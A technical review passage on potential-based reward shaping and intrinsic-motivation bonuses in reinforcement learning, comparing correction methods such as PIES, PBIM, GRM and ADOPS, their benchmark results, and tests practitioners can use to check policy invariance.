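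Prediction errors may never fade if the agent finds a source of randomness. Forbes and colleagues describe an experiment in which Burda and others placed a screen of flashing random images in a simulated maze, and an agent rewarded for surprise became "addicted" to watching it. This is known as the noisy-TV problem. RND is less prone to it, but agents trained with RND can start seeking risk once they have exhausted the easy novelty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) studies a related formal problem, in which an alarm may or may not ever ring and a display produces fresh random bits. Inspecting the alarm at the start gives the agent more evidence about the world than any policy that sometimes skips the inspection. A reward for variation can still favour a policy that learns less, because the random bits vary without revealing anything.

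The usual safeguard is to multiply the bonus by a small weight. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers typically fix this weight in advance and tune it by hand. A small enough weight works. *IncentRL* (2026) proves that adding a penalty of at most C per step, with weight β, lowers the agent's base return by at most βC/(1 − γ). It also proves that the optimal policy stays the same if every state has a single best action with a large enough lead over the others.

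The same reasoning applies to a bonus, but the safe weights can be tiny. In the waiting example, finishing leads by 0.1, so the bound guarantees safety only for bonuses below 0.01 per step of waiting, although the exact limit is 0.1. With γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees safety only below 0.0001, and the exact limit is 0.01.

Some papers claim that a bonus is safe without any such limit, but even a bonus that depends only on the state can change which policy is optimal. The heuristic score in the waiting example was such a bonus, and it made waiting forever the best policy. An appendix to *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (2025) argues that these bonuses leave the optimal policies unchanged, since the total value is the base value plus the value of the bonuses. That sum is correct, but the value of the bonuses depends on which states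 the policy visits.

A bonus in difference form can also go wrong at the end of an episode. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) studies an agent with four simulated needs, such as a need to pick things up. The bonus is the fall in a weighted sum of the squared needs, so it telescopes and its total over an episode has an upper limit, but the return still includes the final value of the sum. Every need starts at 0.5, so if all four weights are 1, an agent that resets its needs to zero on the first step collects a bonus of 4 × 0.5² = 1, as much as a typical goal reward.

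### Leaving the reward alone

After refuting the 2015 method for learning potentials from advice, Behboudian and colleagues proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which does not change the reward at all. The agent has two critics. The main critic learns Q, its estimate of each action's value, from the base reward alone. The second critic is the one from the 2015 method, which learns from the expert's reward A with its sign reversed, using the update

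Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)],

where β is here a learning rate. When the agent acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Φ is again negative for advised actions, so subtracting it favours them. The weight ξ is 1 in the first episode and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the agent learns without shaping, so it converges to the optimal policy whenever an unshaped agent would. Until then, bad advice can mislead it.

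Suppose turning left at a junction is worth 1, turning right is worth 0.8, and a misguided expert adds a bonus of 0.5 for turning right. Once both critics are accurate, the agent compares 1 for left with 0.8 + 0.5ξ for right, so it turns right until ξ drops below 0.4. It starts turning left in the fifth episode if C = 5 and in the thirty-second if C = 50.

In the 2 × 2 grid with misleading advice, PIES reached the optimal policy. With helpful advice, it learned a little faster than an unshaped agent, though both needed only a few episodes. In larger tests, which used only helpful advice, PIES learned faster than the unshaped agent on a 20 × 20 grid (averaged over 50 runs) and a cart-pole task (averaged over 30). It also beat the corrected form of the 2015 method in both.

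Behboudian and colleagues chose C after seeing the results, according to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, the best value was 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. The best values in the larger tasks were 100 and 200. A designer with untested advice doesn't know its quality, and so may set C too low to make full use of good advice or so high that the agent follows bad advice for more of its training. The main critic in these tests also learned the value of the agent's actual behaviour, including its biased choices, so it needs further training after the bias has faded to correct its estimates.

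### Taking the bonus back at the end

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), the method of Forbes and colleagues, pays the bonus as usual and deducts the accumulated amount on the last step of the episode. Each bonus has to be repaid with interest, because the agent discounts a late deduction more heavily than an early bonus. If F_n is the bonus at step n and the episode has N steps, the shaping reward on the last step is

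−(F_0/γ^(N−1) + F_1/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ).

The agent does not receive the last step's own bonus. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 0.2 and 0.3 on the first two of three steps, the deduction on the last step is 0.2/0.81 + 0.3/0.9 = 0.580. The discounted total is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.81 × 0.580 = 0.

Forbes and colleagues derive this from the fact that any stream of bonuses can be written in the difference form. If U_t is the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t onwards, then F_t = U_t − γU_(t+1), so the potential is −U_t. That potential depends on what the agent does later, so it would break the condition on starting potentials. They therefore choose the final potential so that its dependence on the agent's action cancels that of the starting potential, as the general boundary condition allows.

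PBIM is ordinary shaping with a history-dependent potential and a final potential of zero. The potential starts at 0, and each step before the last adds the new bonus and divides the result by γ. In the example, the potential is 0.2/0.9 = 0.222 after the first step and (0.222 + 0.3)/0.9 = 0.580 after the second. The difference form with this potential gives exactly the original bonus on every step but the last. On the last step, the potential drops to zero, so the shaping reward is −0.580.

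The method needs future-agnostic bonuses because the agent's balance must already be fixed when it chooses an action, so no earlier bonus may depend on that action. Novelty and prediction-error bonuses qualify, even if they depend on the current action. Bonuses for empowerment, which measures how much the agent's future actions can affect its surroundings, generally do not. Suppose the program pays a bonus of 0.3 for step 0 only if the agent turns left at step 1. The agent then owes 0.333 more at step 1 if it turns left, so the correction makes turning left look worse by that amount.

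Every episode also has to end. If waiting earns a bonus of 0.2 in the waiting example, an agent that waits once and then finishes has the bonus deducted and gets its base return of 0.9. An agent that waits forever never has anything deducted and collects 2. The balance of bonuses not yet deducted grows too fast for discounting to remove it, which is the unbounded potential that Bahrpeyma warned about. A time limit solves this if the program also deducts the balance at the limit and the critic treats any value after it as zero.

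As with other history-dependent potentials, the critic needs the current potential, here the unpaid balance, as an extra input.

Giving positive bonuses throughout an episode and one large negative correction at the end can also teach the agent that the last part of the episode is bad, although the goal is usually there. The normalised variant subtracts the running average of past bonuses from each new one and computes the final correction from the results. If the average is 0.25, the bonuses in the example become −0.05 and 0.05, and the final correction shrinks from −0.580 to +0.006. Subtracting a running average from the finished shaping reward can break invariance, as shown earlier, but here the final correction accounts for the subtraction because it is computed afterwards.

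### Spreading the repayments

Generalized reward matching (GRM), by the same researchers, lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the program deducts at step t. The shaping reward at step t is

F_t − [m(t, 0)F_0/γ^t + m(t, 1)F_1/γ^(t−1) + … + m(t, t)F_t].

The matching function's shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the program must not deduct a bonus before the agent has received it. The potential is again the total of bonuses received but not yet deducted. PBIM is the special case in which the program deducts every bonus on the last step. At the other extreme, the program deducts each bonus on the step where the agent receives it, which leaves no shaping. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based shaping reward that meets their boundary condition.

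In the experiments, each bonus is cancelled after a fixed delay of D steps, or on the last step if that comes sooner. The table shows the earlier example with a delay of one step.

| Step | Bonus | PBIM | GRM, delay 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.078 |
| 2 (last) | 0 | −0.580 | −0.3/0.9 = −0.333 |
| Discounted total | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |

### Tests on DoorKey and Cliff Walking

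The first test used the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, where the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The bonus was α/n on the nth visit to a position within an episode, counted separately with and without the key. This bonus rewards delay. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, staying one more step on a newly reached tile adds a bonus of 0.0125, while the delay reduces the discounted value of later rewards by at most 0.005. The next two steps there add 0.0083 and 0.00625, so an agent that maximises reward plus bonus may spend up to three extra steps on each tile. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the extra step adds 0.0025 but reduces the value of later rewards by about 0.01 near the goal, so it isn't worth taking there.

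The table gives the average episode length at the end of training (shorter is better) and the number of training steps the agent needed in the harder setting. Episodes last at most 640 steps.

| Bonus | Length, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Length, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Million steps to converge, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 634.8 | Never |
| Uncorrected | 37.3 | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 634.7 | Never |
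| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| GRM, delay 1 | 36.2 | 35.7 | 5.86 |
| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 36.9 | 37.5 | 1.67 |
| GRM, delay 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 1.18 |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 36.8 | 38.0 | 1.19 |

In the harder setting, the agent reached the goal with the uncorrected bonus, but its episodes were about 25 steps too long. GRM with a delay of ten steps removed nearly all of this excess and also learned about five times faster. PBIM without normalisation never learned the task. Normalised PBIM learned quickly but converged to episodes about 14 steps too long, although its shaped task has the same optimal policies as the base task. The agent had a recurrent network, so it could in principle have tracked how much bonus it had accumulated, but by the end of training it had not learned that the detours were worthless.

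In the easier setting, the uncorrected bonus did little harm, and the corrections brought less benefit. The agent with the uncorrected bonus converged after 1.46 million steps, compared with 1.67 million for normalised PBIM and 2.95 million for the agent with no bonus. GRM with a one-step delay and no normalisation took 5.39 million.

Forbes and colleagues report the spread across 16 parallel copies of the environment, so it doesn't measure how much the results would vary between independent training runs. The unshaped agent learned the task with γ = 0.99 and failed completely with γ = 0.995, which suggests that small changes can have large effects here.

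In Cliff Walking, the agent must cross a small grid from the bottom left to the bottom right without stepping on the cliff in between. The reward is −1 for each step, −100 for falling and +100 for reaching the goal. The best route takes 13 steps and returns 88. An agent can learn this without a bonus, so the test shows only whether a bonus does harm. Forbes and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, with ten runs per method and an RND bonus.

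The unshaped agent found the best route after about 500 episodes. The agent with the uncorrected bonus needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards, and it still took a longer route. In the final test, without random moves, only the unshaped agent and the two GRM agents with a delay of one step took the best route consistently. The normalised versions generally learned faster than the others. The agents stored their values in a table that doesn't record how much of the bonus is yet to be cancelled, which may be why those with longer delays did worse.

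A version with a grid 50 cells wide was meant to be hard enough to need a bonus, but the unshaped agent did about as well as the best corrected agents, with an average return of about 48 out of a possible 49.

### Correcting with the critic's own estimates

PBIM and GRM make the agent's expected total of future bonuses independent of its next action. Policy invariance is a weaker condition, since it only requires that the best actions remain the best. For example, a bonus equal to the base reward doubles the reward without changing any optimal policy, but PBIM and GRM would cancel it.

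Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, use the critic to change a bonus only where it would reverse a preference. Their method, ADOPS, needs separate estimates for the base reward and the bonus. Let V_E be the expected base return from the current state under the current policy, V_I the expected return in bonuses, and Q_E the base value of the action the agent takes. With the bonus F, the action is worth

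Q_E + F + γV_I(s′)

in total, and the benchmark is V_E + V_I, which is what the agent expects from this state on average. The correction has two cases.

- If the action is worse than average for the base task (Q_E < V_E), the program lowers the bonus until the action's total is just below the benchmark. If the total is already below it, the program changes nothing.
- If the action is at least average for the base task, the program raises the bonus until the total reaches the benchmark. If the total is already there, the program changes nothing.

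Suppose that in the waiting example, waiting gives a bonus of 0.2 and the agent currently always finishes, so V_E = 1 and V_I = 0. Waiting is worth 0.9 for the base task and 1.1 with the bonus, making it the better choice. ADOPS lowers the bonus to just under 0.1, so the total is just under 1 and finishing remains better. A bonus of 0.05 would not have reversed the preference, so ADOPS would have left it unchanged.

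The method allows tasks that never end and bonuses that depend on later actions, but its proof assumes that the learning algorithm never settles on what Forbes and colleagues call an unstable policy. Always waiting is such a policy in the waiting example, with V_E = 0 and V_I = 0.2/0.1 = 2. Finishing is better for the base task, so ADOPS raises the total for finishing from 1 to the benchmark of 2. But waiting is also worth 2, so the agent has no reason to switch. If the agent finishes even occasionally, finishing is worth more than waiting and the agent learns to prefer it. An agent that keeps exploring therefore learns to finish, but one that has stopped exploring may not.

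The proof also assumes that V_E, Q_E and V_I are exact. If the critic wrongly puts the base value of waiting at 1.05 instead of 0.9, ADOPS treats waiting as a good action and leaves the whole bonus of 0.2 in place. Waiting is then worth 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 and finishing is worth 1, so the agent waits. The protection depends on the critic ranking the action correctly against the average. With γ = 0.99, finishing is worth 1 and waiting once is worth 0.99, so an error of just over one per cent can remove the protection.

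Forbes and colleagues address this in a short remark, where they also assume that the value estimates converge with bounded error. They conclude that ADOPS then has the same convergence property as the unshaped algorithm. The remark gives no bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of optimal for a given error. In practice, ADOPS preserves the optimal policy only if the critic eventually ranks the relevant actions correctly, including those the agent has stopped taking.

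### Results on Montezuma's Revenge

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which an agent rarely earns any points without an exploration bonus. Forbes and colleagues compared the corrections on this game, with RND as the bonus. They ran most methods 20 times, GRM 10 times and each version of PBIM once. They left the game's rewards unclipped because clipping would remove the difference between rewards of 1,000 and 2,000 and could change the optimal policy.

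PBIM never scored a point. Episodes in the game can last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonuses was 0.99, so the repayment for a bonus on the first step grows by a factor of 1/0.99^4,500, or more than 10^19. The researchers observed penalties of this size. The agent almost immediately became certain of a single action, which was to stand still, and stopped exploring. In DoorKey, with at most 640 steps, the same factor is about 620 for γ = 0.99 and 25 for γ = 0.995. (The 2025 paper also misprints the formula for the deduction and divides by γ once too often. For the bonuses of 0.2 and 0.3, it would deduct 0.645 instead of 0.580.)

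GRM did better with shorter delays, but even with the best delay, one step, it scored significantly below the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.009 with normalisation and 0.031 without). Exploding subtractions can't explain this, since the amount subtracted one step later is only about one per cent larger than the bonus. A more likely cause is that the shaping reward is then almost exactly the change in novelty from one step to the next. If novelty stays roughly constant at F, the agent receives about −(1 − γ)F/γ per step, which is a small penalty for being somewhere new. Forbes and colleagues gave this explanation for the failure of the same version in DoorKey.

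The PIES experiment multiplied the RND bonus itself by a weight that fell to zero halfway through training, whereas the original PIES method biases the agent's choices. The score rose well at first, then dropped as the weight approached zero and never recovered. It ended below the score with the uncorrected bonus, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

All three versions of ADOPS scored higher than the uncorrected bonus. The plain version applies the full correction from the start. ADOPES phases the correction in from zero to full strength, because the critic's estimates are poor early in training. The third version also halves the RND bonus. All three beat PIES (p < 0.0001). The researchers report a significant improvement over the uncorrected bonus only for ADOPES (p = 0.038), and it would not remain significant after adjusting for the three versions tested. The version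 with the halved bonus learned fastest, so part of PIES's early success may have come from its smaller bonus.

These scores show that the correction did not remove the benefit of the bonus. Like the earlier Atari scores, they don't test policy invariance.

### What each repair costs

| | PIES | PBIM | GRM | ADOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus allowed | Any | Any that does not depend on later actions | Any that does not depend on later actions | Any |
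| What the designer or program must know | A suitable speed of decay | When the episode ends, and the unpaid balance | When the episode ends, the unpaid balance and a good delay | Accurate separate values for base reward and bonus |
| When invariance holds | At convergence, after the fade | Always, if episodes end | Always, if episodes end | At convergence, with accurate estimates and a learner that leaves unstable policies |
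| Does learning speed up? | With good advice in small tasks. A faded RND bonus failed in *Montezuma's Revenge* | In DoorKey if normalised, not in *Montezuma's Revenge* | In DoorKey with a delay of ten, not in *Montezuma's Revenge* | Yes in *Montezuma's Revenge*, with modest evidence |

"Always" in the table refers to the optimal policies of the shaped task, which the agent still has to find.

For PBIM and GRM, making the bonus safe conflicts with letting it guide the agent. An agent that could predict every repayment would see that no action changes its total of future bonuses, and would ignore them. The bonus can therefore guide the agent only until it learns about the repayments. Forbes and colleagues describe this in terms of the reward horizon, the delay between an action and the reward that results from it. If repayments have a long horizon, the bonus guides the agent for longer, but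 the agent trained with normalised PBIM in DoorKey was still taking detours when training ended. If the horizon is short, the agent learns to disregard the bonus before it has solved the task. The best delay was ten steps in DoorKey and one in *Montezuma's Revenge*, so the right choice for a new task isn't obvious.

PIES has the same problem with how fast its bonus decays. If the bonus disappears early, it can't help the agent with later discoveries, and if it disappears late, the agent has little time to undo its effects.

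ADOPS cancels only the part of a bonus that would reverse a preference, but it judges preferences by the critic's current value estimates. Suppose the agent knows an exit worth 0.5 and has never entered a corridor that leads to a reward worth 1. The critic values the corridor at 0, and the novelty bonus for entering it is 0.8, so without a correction the agent would try it. ADOPS classes the corridor as a bad action and lowers the bonus to just under 0.5, so an agent that always picks the higher total takes the exit and never finds the larger reward. An agent that chooses partly at random would still enter the corridor, but the bonus would no longer encourage it to. ADOPES avoids this early in training, when the correction is still weak, but the agent has to discover the corridor before the correction reaches full strength.

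## How can a practitioner check that the guarantee holds?

The learning curve often looks normal even when the guarantee fails, because good advice speeds up learning whether or not it also biases the agent. A practitioner therefore has to test the five conditions directly. The first check below needs only the source code, and the last ones need full training runs. No single check covers all five conditions.

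### List everything the potential reads

A practitioner can list every input to the potential, including indirect ones such as prompt text, memory kept between steps, running statistics, and the weights of a network that is still learning. They can then check, for each input, whether the agent's current action can affect it before the shaping reward subtracts the potential (condition 4), and whether the critic receives it (condition 5). An input passes if it is fixed before the agent acts and the critic either receives it or can infer it from what it receives.

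In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents that fail the second part. Each agent crosses a 9 × 9 grid but sees only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch around it. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, computed from the full map, so two places that look the same to the critic can have different potentials. The paper's results, described below, suggest that this may matter.

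Müller and Kudenko write that the only requirement on the potential in tasks with finite episodes is a value of zero in terminal states. This is correct if the potential depends only on the state and the program uses the right shaping formula. Checking only the terminal value will miss a potential that takes the last action as an input. The inventory of inputs misses arithmetic errors, and it depends on someone noticing every one.

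### Probe the potential

Probing the potential catches inputs that the inventory missed, even when the potential comes from a hosted model. The practitioner first scores the same state twice. If the two scores differ, the program has to store and reuse the arrival score (condition 2). The practitioner then scores the state after different last actions, using the exact prompts that the training program would send. The average score should be the same for each last action. If it isn't, condition 5 fails unless the critic also receives the last action.

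The probe has to detect small gaps, because with γ = 0.99 a gap just over 0.01 can make delay optimal. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two averages of 200 scores each has a standard error of 0.005, so a gap of 0.01 is only just detectable, and twenty calls per prompt would not be enough. Probing also covers only the states someone chose to score, and it does not test how the program combines the scores.

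### Compare shaped and base returns

The return-difference test checks the formula. The practitioner collects trajectories that begin in the same state and uses the agent's own γ to compute two discounted returns for each, one from the base rewards and one from the shaped rewards. If the potential depends only on the state, the shaped return minus the base return must equal −Φ of the start state for every trajectory, whatever the agent did. In the waiting example, the difference is −1.5. The table shows the difference for the correct code and for five faults from earlier sections.

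| Shaping code | Finish now | Wait one step, then finish | Wait for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Discount missing | −1.5 | −1.35 | 0 |
| Potential of the arrival state added as a score | 0 | 1.35 | 13.5 |
| Final potential of −2 | −3.3 | −3.12 | −1.5 |
| Arrival scores 0.2 too high | −1.5 | −1.32 | 0.3 |
| Potential of 0.5 for finishing, 0 for waiting | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

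The pattern of differences helps to locate the fault. A difference that changes with the length of the trajectory suggests a missing discount or mismatched scores, one that changes with the ending suggests a non-zero final potential, and one that changes with the first action suggests an action-dependent potential. The test trajectories therefore need to vary in length, ending and first action. For example, *PhysEDA* (2026), on learning methods for chip design, proves invariance by comparing trajectories that share a start state and an end state. But its agent starts from an empty layout and chooses the final one, so the proof does not compare the different layouts the agent could produce. Unless the code gives finished layouts a potential of zero, the shaping favours some of them over others, and a test on trajectories with different endings would show this.

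The sums must be discounted, because correct shaping can otherwise look faulty. In the waiting example, the undiscounted shaping rewards sum to −1.5 for finishing at once and −1.65 for waiting once and then finishing. The test should also use complete trajectories, since the sum over a fragment still includes a term for the potential of its last state. The rewards tested should be those the learner receives, after any clipping and normalisation. If these fail the test but the raw rewards pass, the fault is in the processing that follows the shaping code.

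Some training setups change the expected number:

- If an episode reaches a time limit after N steps and the critic bootstraps past it, the difference should be γ^NΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). If the critic treats the limit as a true ending, the difference should be −Φ(s_0). In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the extra term is at most 4 per cent of the largest potential.
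- If the program relabels a replay buffer, it should store an episode number and a step number with each transition. The tester can then reassemble whole episodes after relabelling, and the difference should be −Φ(s_0) under the current version of the potential.
- If the potential changes as the agent acts, the difference should be minus the start state's potential in the version that was in force when the episode began.
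- If the scores are noisy and the program stores them, the difference should equal minus the stored score of the start state, which varies between episodes. If the program scores each state twice, the differences scatter, and the tester should check whether their average changes with the length of the episode.

If the potential is still being learned, the tester should repeat the comparison of shaped and unshaped returns late in training. The 2015 method for turning advice into a potential starts every potential at zero, so when measured from the first step of training, the two returns are equal for every first action and the method appears to pass. When measured from a later step, the difference between them varies with the first action, which shows that the guarantee fails.

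The test covers conditions 1 to 4 but not condition 5. In the earlier example where two actions lead to the same state M with different potentials, every trajectory passes, but a critic that bootstraps after one step learns the wrong action. The test also doesn't examine the critic's targets, so it won't detect a critic that treats a time limit differently from the tester.

### Solve a small version exactly

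In a task with a few hundred states, the practitioner can compute the optimal policies with and without shaping using value iteration, which repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best available sum of immediate reward and γ times the next state's value until the values settle. Each state's optimal value with shaping should equal its optimal value without shaping minus Φ(s), and the same actions should be optimal in every state, including ties.

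This test should use large, varied potentials, because a fault can leave the best action unchanged when the potentials are small. In the waiting example, the missing discount changes the best action only if the potential is above 1. At exactly 1 the two actions tie, and a solver that returns only one best action may report the right one. Since the theorem covers any bounded potential, random potentials several times larger than the goal reward make a good test.

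An exact solution can also clear a bonus that is not in difference form. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the precise condition for a known environment. A changed reward R₂ keeps the set of optimal policies if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

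average of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Ψ plays the part of the new optimal value. Suppose waiting earns a bonus of 0.05 in the waiting example. With Ψ = 1 for the waiting state and 0 for the end, finishing gives 1 and waiting gives 0.05 + 0.9 = 0.95, so the condition holds. With a bonus of 0.2, waiting gives 1.1, which exceeds 1, and no other Ψ works.

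Skalse and colleagues also show that the reward changes that preserve a policy depend on the kind of agent. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves optimal policies unchanged, but it changes the policy of an agent that balances reward against randomness at a fixed weight, because smaller rewards make such an agent act more randomly. Potential-based shaping leaves both kinds of policy unchanged.

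Solving a small version of the task exactly tests the reward function but not the learner, so it misses faults in the critic's inputs or the replay buffer. It also misses faults in anything the small version leaves out, such as a time limit or a normaliser.

### Train with a deliberately bad potential

A practitioner can test the whole program by reversing the potential, so that it is high where it should be low, and training until the learning curve has been flat for a long time. If the guarantee holds and the agent explores enough, it should recover and reach the same base return as an unshaped agent. This kind of test showed that the 2015 advice method did not keep the guarantee, which the original experiments had missed because they used only helpful advice.

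The bad potential has to be large enough for a fault to affect the result. In the waiting example, the exact solutions showed that a potential of 0.8 would not reveal the missing discount. But a larger potential also slows learning when the code is correct, so a short run could make correct code look broken. The simple critic described earlier needed 4 tries at waiting to correct a potential of 1.5 with γ = 0.9, and it would need 26 for a potential of 15. With γ = 0.99, the numbers are 41 and 270.

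A third group of runs, alongside the unshaped agent and the agent under test, helps separate a fault in the code from the effect of a large potential. It uses the same bad potential in a plain, hand-checked difference form. If the agent under test recovers much later than this third group, or never, the fault is in the code. Each group needs several random seeds and more than one exploration rate, since an agent that stops exploring too early can get stuck under either version. Even then, a pass covers only the wrong behaviours that this task and this potential could have encouraged.

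### Log the base reward separately

Every training run should record the base reward separately, and evaluation should use only the base reward. The combined reward can rank episodes wrongly even when the shaping is correct. Some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents never learned to reach the goal and went round in loops until the time limit. The undiscounted combined reward for these episodes was between 2.51 and 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for an episode that reached the goal. The potential is negative, so each step far from the goal gives a small positive amount, and these amounts add up over 324 steps.

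Discounting removes the contradiction. The start state has a potential of −1, so shaping adds 1 to the discounted return of any episode that reaches the goal. An agent that gets there in 20 steps collects about 0.78 in discounted base reward, for a total of about 1.78, while an agent that loops near the start until the limit gets about 0.96.

A separate log shows only how well the agent does by the base reward, which may itself be poor. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods that use language models to write and revise rewards, found that 9 of 67 learned policies for simulated humanoid robots earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and that human raters judged all nine movements unnatural. Policy-invariant shaping would not have corrected this flaw, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

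### Distances between reward functions

Researchers have also developed ways to compare two reward functions directly, without training an agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC, a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. It first converts each reward function R into a standard form,

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

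where the program draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently at random. If R contains a shaping term, raising Φ(s) lowers the first reward and raises −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount. The terms in Φ(s′) cancel in the same way, so every correctly shaped version of a reward has the same standard form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

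Distances of this kind need a trusted reward to compare against, which designers of learned rewards usually lack. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) points out that shaping an existing reward is the exception, because the base reward is the trusted one. A correct implementation should be at distance zero from the base reward.

Any distance above rounding error, even a small one, is therefore a failure. In the waiting example, suppose all four transitions between the waiting state and the end get equal weight, including the impossible ones out of the end. The correctly shaped reward is then at distance 0 from the base reward. The version without the discount is at a distance of only about 0.15, yet its best policy is to wait for ever. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on how much return an agent can lose at a given distance. In this example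 the bound is more than 40, although the agent can lose at most 1.

The distance also depends on the choice of transitions. If the set contains only the agent's two real moves, finishing and waiting, the distance for the faulty version is 0, because any two points lie on a straight line and correlation ignores scale. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage, but EPIC then evaluates rewards on transitions that can never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards are unreliable on such transitions, and it adjusts the standard form to account for the environment's dynamics. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the case where the data contain few of the possible transitions.

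*STARC* (2023) gives the most complete theory, a family of distances between rewards that use the environment's transition probabilities. As *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains, one such distance replaces each reward with the smallest reward equivalent to it, divides that by its size, and measures the gap between the results. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, and changes that leave the average reward of each action the same. A STARC distance of zero therefore means that two rewards agree on the full ranking of policies, not just on the best ones. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), STARC distances bound the possible loss from below as well as from above. Gleave and colleagues had shown that no distance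 can give a lower bound in every environment. For instance, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, errors in the reward cause no loss. STARC avoids this limit by working with one known environment at a time.

None of these distances can certify a changing or history-dependent reward, because they compare functions of s, a and s′. If the potential changes between two visits, the same transition has two rewards, so there is no single function to convert. Checking one frozen version doesn't help, because the fault may come from the change between versions. For example, if code takes both potential terms from the current version and then updates it, each frozen version is at distance zero from the base reward, yet in the earlier example this code made waiting one step the best policy. A history-dependent potential can be handled by making the history part of the state, but EPIC's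 standard form then averages over random pairs of histories, most of which could never follow one another. The distances also don't check the critic's inputs, which are the usual problem with such potentials.

Muslimani and colleagues propose a check based on rankings, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It measures how well the order of trajectories by return agrees with a reference order, from 1 for full agreement to −1 for full reversal. They prove that potential-based shaping preserves the order if and only if the trajectories share the same distribution of start states. In the waiting example, with base returns as the reference, the correct code scores 1 and the code without the discount scores −1. But if the potential is 0.5 instead of 1.5, the faulty code also scores 1. The return-difference test detects the missing discount in both cases, so it is stricter as well as easier to run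 when the base reward is available.

### How practitioners check rewards today

The usual check is to train an agent and look at what it does. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that trial-and-error design was pervasive among published reward functions for self-driving cars, and proposed eight sanity checks that don't depend on the learning algorithm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a similar pattern in automated systems, some of which screen a generated reward for coding errors before training on it. One method, CARD, also checks that the reward ranks stored successful trajectories above failed ones. This check would catch the missing discount only if the stored failures included long waits and the potential was large. The same paper uses EPIC, but only to study how much rewards change from one revision to the next.

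Ranking checks may be spreading. In Muslimani and colleagues' study, 11 practitioners picked rewards that trained good policies 41 per cent more often when they had access to the coefficient. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the coefficient to evaluate learned rewards because training policies in its environments would take too many resources. Neither study tests shaping code. There seems to be no published evidence that practitioners routinely apply the return-difference test, the probes or a reward distance to their shaping before they claim policy invariance, and no survey has measured how often they do.

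### When the form is right and the agent does worse

Correct shaping can still slow an agent down or leave it stuck, and an equivalence that Wiewiora proved in 2003 explains much of this. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares two agents that store an estimate for every state and action. One receives shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with estimates that are higher by Φ(s). Given the same experiences, both agents change their estimates by the same amount at every update. They also behave identically if they choose actions by the differences between estimates, as most agents do. In the waiting example, a potential of 1.5 is equivalent to starting the estimates for both actions at 1.5. The estimate for finishing drops to 1 after one try, while the estimate for waiting falls to 1.35, 1.215, 1.094 and then 0.984. The agent therefore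 gives up on waiting after four tries, as the shaped agent did.

Because of this equivalence, a question about shaping is also a question about starting estimates. An agent whose starting estimates are far too low may settle on the first action that gives it any reward. Wiewiora cites earlier results that such an agent can take time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal even once, whereas high starting estimates keep the time polynomial in deterministic tasks. The proof of equivalence requires a fixed potential and a table of estimates. A neural network changes its estimates for many states at every update, so the equivalence is only a guide for agents that use one. In continuous tasks, shaping can also add information that the critic could not have stored as a starting value.

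*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) analyzes how a potential's scale and offset affect learning. The first time an agent tries an action, the action's estimated value rises only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the starting estimate. With a helpful potential, the shaped reward should exceed this threshold only on steps that increase the potential.

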